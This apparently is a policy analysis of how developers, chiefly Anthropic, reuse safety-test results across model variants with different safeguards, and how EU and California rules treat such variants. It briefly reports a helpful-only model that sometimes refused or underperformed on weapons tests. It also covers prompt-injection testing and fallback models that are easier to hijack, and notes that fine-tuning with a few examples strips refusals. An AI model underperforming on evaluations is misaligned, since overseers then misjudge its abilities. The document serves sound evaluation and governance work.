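| Hacking ability | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Safeguards would hide what the model can do |
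| Refusals and care for users | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Version 5.1, with and without the claude.ai system prompt | To compare the model alone with what users get |
| Bias | Fable 5 left out of one test | Mythos 5.1 | In June, Anthropic judged Fable's extra safeguards irrelevant |
| Prompt injection | Mythos 5 | Fable 5.1 | June: to isolate the model's own behavior. September: most people use Fable, and outside testers must keep the classifiers on |
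| Alignment | Mythos 5, with a smaller audit of Fable 5 | Mythos 5.1, with a smaller audit of Fable 5.1 | The main audit covers the model, the smaller one the safeguards and fallback |
| Capability benchmarks | Mythos 5 or Fable 5, depending on the benchmark | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 or both | Mythos shows the model's ability, Fable what the public gets |

In November, Anthropic published scores for both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Testing both versions costs more, but readers don't have to infer one version's score from the other's.

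Readers also need to know which version produced a score, and Anthropic hasn't always made this clear. Two days after publishing the June card, it corrected the labels on figures for three benchmarks from "Mythos" to "Fable". In the summary of the September card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on Gray Swan's fixed prompt injection attacks. But it ran those attacks on Fable 5.1 with the classifiers on, and fallback models answered 23% of the runs. It was applying results from the public version to the restricted one, the reverse of what it had done in June, and it didn't comment on the change. The claim is probably true, since very few attacks worked on Fable 5.1 itself, but nobody had reported how Mythos 5.1 handles the attacks that the classifiers removed.

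### When safeguards are irrelevant to a test

Anthropic's reason for leaving Fable 5 out of a bias test is plausible. A question that tests for stereotypes about older people, for example, shouldn't trigger classifiers that detect topics such as hacking and biology, so Fable should give the same answers as Mythos.

There is a simple way to check such a judgment. If the prompts, tools and settings are the same, safeguards can change a result only on the requests they flag. Chance variation aside, the two versions' scores can therefore differ by no more than the flagged share:

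|score of the public version − score of the model alone| ≤ f

Here f is the fraction of test requests that the safeguards block or pass to another model. For longer tasks, it is the fraction of tasks in which they do this at least once. When f is zero, as in Andon Labs' vending-machine test, a Mythos result applies to Fable directly. When f is 95%, as in one of the September coding tests, the formula allows almost any difference between the two versions' results.

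If f, the share of questions the safeguards flag, is small, one version's bias test result can stand in for the other's when the score is something like the percentage of unbiased answers. With an f of 0.5%, the score can change by at most half a point. But a small f isn't enough when the test measures rare failures. A half-point increase would double an attack success rate of 0.5%, so the same f could make a prompt injection result badly misleading.

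Testers should measure f instead of guessing it from the topic. None of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 concerned cybersecurity, yet Fable 5.1 scored about five points below Mythos 5.1 because safeguards intervened. By the formula, the safeguards must have intervened on at least one task in 20, unless chance produced part of the gap. Anthropic could measure f by running Mythos once with Fable's classifiers recording what they would flag but blocking nothing. The same run would provide the model's own score and the limit on how far Fable's score could differ from it.

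Even if nothing were flagged, the bias result might not apply to the claude.ai app, because the app has its own system prompt. In the self-harm tests, that prompt changed the results far more than the choice between Fable and Mythos did. The omission is therefore sound for developers who use Fable without a system prompt, but the app needs its own test.

### Helpful-only versions in weapons tests

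In June, Anthropic ran three kinds of weapons test on an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5, trained without the usual refusals. In red teaming, experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Uplift trials measured how much it helped people plan an attack. Automated tests covered tasks relevant to known biological weapons. The automated tests relevant to novel weapons did not tend to trigger refusals, and Anthropic ran those on the final Mythos 5.

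Testing a helpful-only version in place of the final model is sound if the two have similar relevant skills. Anthropic expected that they did but did not compare them to check. An earlier version may lack skills the final model gained later in training. The helpful-only version also showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic didn't think this changed its conclusions. Both problems would make the final model look less dangerous than it is.

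The September card reports that red teamers found the model made overoptimistic plans, got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic noted that such faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the final one. But it also cited weak ideas, poor calibration and frequent mistakes as reasons why Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. If the final model has fewer of these faults, there is less support for that conclusion.

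A modest underestimate could matter for novel weapons, because Anthropic was already less sure than before that Mythos 5 was below its threshold for them. Anthropic already applies the protections meant for models that can help with known weapons, so the risk of error matters much less there.

Testing different versions can also make it hard to compare results over time. In one exercise, teams of one biologist and one AI expert had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. In June, two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Anthropic considered this its strongest single sign of progress toward the novel-weapons threshold. In September, the specialist teams came out slightly ahead. Anthropic wrote that the June exercise used the final Mythos 5. In September, it listed only the automated tests as using the final model and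 said that participants in the human-run tests generally had the helpful-only version. The weaker September result could therefore come from the new model, the small number of teams, or the use of the helpful-only version.

The September card is inconsistent about which version was tested. In the summary of risk findings, Anthropic says that all the evaluations used the final Mythos 5.1, but a few pages later it says that several scores come from the earlier helpful-only version. The later passage is more detailed and probably correct.

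Anthropic could check whether the helpful-only version is a fair stand-in for the final model by running both on the automated novel-weapons tests, which the final model rarely refuses. Matching scores would be good evidence that the helpful-only version is also a fair stand-in on other tasks. Expert ratings vary too much to show this. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4.

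### Limits borrowed from a more capable model

Anthropic has also drawn conclusions about one model from tests of a stronger one. One of its risk thresholds covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 fell short of this threshold partly by treating a more capable earlier model, presumably Mythos Preview, as an upper limit on their abilities. If the stronger model can't do something, the weaker one shouldn't be able to either.

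Anthropic couldn't use that reasoning for Mythos 5 because none of its earlier models was more capable, so it had to assess Mythos 5 directly. It found that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress.

A finding of danger can carry over from a weaker model to a stronger one. In September, Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. It assumed the model could, partly because it had already assumed the same of less capable models.

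Both inferences require one model to be at least as good as the other at the dangerous task, and overall rank is only a rough guide to that. Opus 5.5 outscored Mythos 5.1 on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, although Mythos 5.1 belongs to a higher line of models. A developer who treated the Mythos score as an upper limit for every Opus model would have been wrong on that test.

We also can't infer a model's dispositions from a limit on its abilities. Opus 4.8 is less capable than Mythos Preview but was much easier to hijack in the June coding tests, so each model needs its own test of resistance to prompt injection.

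Wider release can add risks even when ability doesn't increase. In June, Anthropic examined the risks that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. It hadn't needed to consider these two risks for Mythos Preview, but they became relevant because the public would use the new model as Fable 5. Both risks had also applied to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were weaker than Mythos Preview but available to everyone.

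Anthropic's policy now allows some reliance on tests of other models, since the company may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. That is reasonable for dangerous abilities, as long as a quick test confirms that the new model is weaker in the relevant field.

### How OpenAI and Google report variants

Whether OpenAI reuses one version's test results for another mostly depends on how much has changed between them. It relied largely on GPT-5.5's safety results for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computation. But it gave the retrained GPT-6 Cyber a separate system card, and it reported GPT-6.1 Terra's own results in an addendum to Astra's card.

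OpenAI was less thorough when it announced GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber without full safety results. The parent model's results were least informative for these two versions because OpenAI had retrained the models' refusal behavior.

Google described the larger and smaller Gemini 2.5 models in one technical report in 2025, but it published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which uses extra computation on hard problems. OpenAI, by contrast, used the original model as a proxy for this kind of variant.

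A joint document can work as well as separate ones. Anthropic's joint cards make it easy to compare Fable with Mythos when both have scores. The joint format causes problems when a reader can't tell which configuration a score describes, or when a customer gets a retrained model before its tests are public.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic's compliance framework covers.

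The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must normally have passed a full risk assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. The developer then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

1. It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
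2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

If these conditions hold, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

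For cyberattacks, Fable probably meets the second and third conditions with Mythos as the reference, because it has the same weights and stricter safeguards. Whether it meets the first condition is less certain, because Fable reaches far more people and the Code lists the number of users as a source of risk. Mythos could not use Fable as its reference, because Mythos has weaker safeguards. Under the Code, it is therefore easier to justify inferring from the less protected version to the more protected one, as Anthropic did in June.

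But the clause doesn't directly support Anthropic's claim about prompt injection. It covers systemic risks, and the four that every developer must assess are loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

#### Smaller models and unknown differences

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos illustrates the clause with a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, they need little extra work. This saves effort where the main danger comes from what a model can do, because the smaller models are less capable.

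The clause is weaker on tendencies than on abilities. A developer must test abilities to meet the second condition, but the third refers only to "known" differences, and a developer that has never measured a smaller model's tendencies may not know of any. Without its message board test, for example, OpenAI might not have known that GPT-6 Sol sometimes follows harmful instructions that the larger Astra ignored. However, the Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, which gives the AI Office some basis for asking for more evidence.

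Even comparisons of ability can be unclear. On Anthropic's older version of a virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the updated version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic considers the changes too small to matter, and a regulator would probably agree, but the example shows that whether one model's results can stand in for the other's can depend on what counts as negligible.

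#### Which versions a developer must assess

Under the Code, a "model" may have many versions with different training, tools or safeguards. A developer's risk assessment generally has to cover the most advanced versions, including those with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. For Anthropic, that means both Mythos and Fable. Anthropic's report to the AI Office must describe how the versions differ and compare the risks with and without safeguards.

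The Code also expects evaluation teams to have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Anthropic's requirement in September that outside testers keep the classifiers on seems to conflict with this, but the Code allows for security precautions, and Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions without harmlessness training. Gray Swan was also testing prompt injection, which isn't one of the four named risks.

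#### When a modified model counts as new

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's life at its main pretraining run and count anything the developer does to it afterward as part of the same model. Under these guidelines, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model, and so are GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though retraining removed most of Sol's refusals of offensive requests. However, the developer must keep assessing risks throughout the model's life, so it can't treat the earlier assessment as final.

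The European Commission applies a different test when another company modifies the model. According to its *General FAQ*, that company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, emphasizes that this threshold never applies to the original developer. A modifying company that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

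The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its safety has changed. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only ten training examples, and a company could do something similar to a modern model while staying far below the compute threshold.

The Commission also won't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk group. Anthropic can count Fable's classifiers as a way of reducing the risk, but can't argue that they exempt Fable from the duties. These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

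### California's rule on modified models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which created the Act, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

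The Act leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. They must follow that framework, and California's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. Two companies could therefore make the same change and disagree about whether it requires a new report.

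This flexibility suits a field in which methods change quickly, but it gives developers a reason to set a high threshold for what counts as a substantial modification. In December 2025, Anthropic supported the same standard in its proposals for a wider transparency framework, which would have developers update system cards when they substantially modify a model.

### When only the safeguards change

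None of these rules gives a simple answer when a company changes the classifiers but not the weights. The table shows the most likely reading of each rule.

| Change by the original developer | A new model under EU guidance? | A fresh assessment under the EU Code? | A new report in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter classifiers, same weights | No | Usually not | Probably not |
| Looser or no classifiers, same weights | No | Yes, if the case for accepting the risk depended on them | Unclear; depends on the developer's framework |
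| Further training | No | Yes, if it undermines the case for accepting the risk | Yes, if the developer considers the change substantial |

The Code comes closest to covering changes in safeguards. A developer must update its report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. If the developer's own change to the model is the reason, it must finish a full assessment before releasing that change. Removing Fable's cybersecurity classifiers would very likely require a full assessment, because the Code counts versions with different safeguards as versions of the model. The Code also mentions material changes in how people use a model, so Anthropic might have to reassess the risk if it approved many more customers for Mythos, even without changing any weights or classifiers.

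California's law is unclear about whether changing a model's classifiers counts as modifying the model. It describes the computing power used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that modifying a model means training it and that a change of classifiers wouldn't count. But it also defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs from inputs, and someone could argue that this includes the filters around the weights. On either reading, a company that quietly dropped a safeguard while still advertising it could violate the law, which bars materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

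Anthropic has updated a system card when only the safeguards changed. On June 11, after dropping Fable 5's hidden safeguard, it revised the card and listed the changes at the front.

Stricter classifiers are the hardest case for these rules. They reduce the risk of misuse, which a regulator would normally see as an improvement, but they can also send more requests to a fallback model that is easier to hijack. Neither the Code nor the California law clearly requires a developer to repeat its prompt injection tests after making its classifiers stricter.
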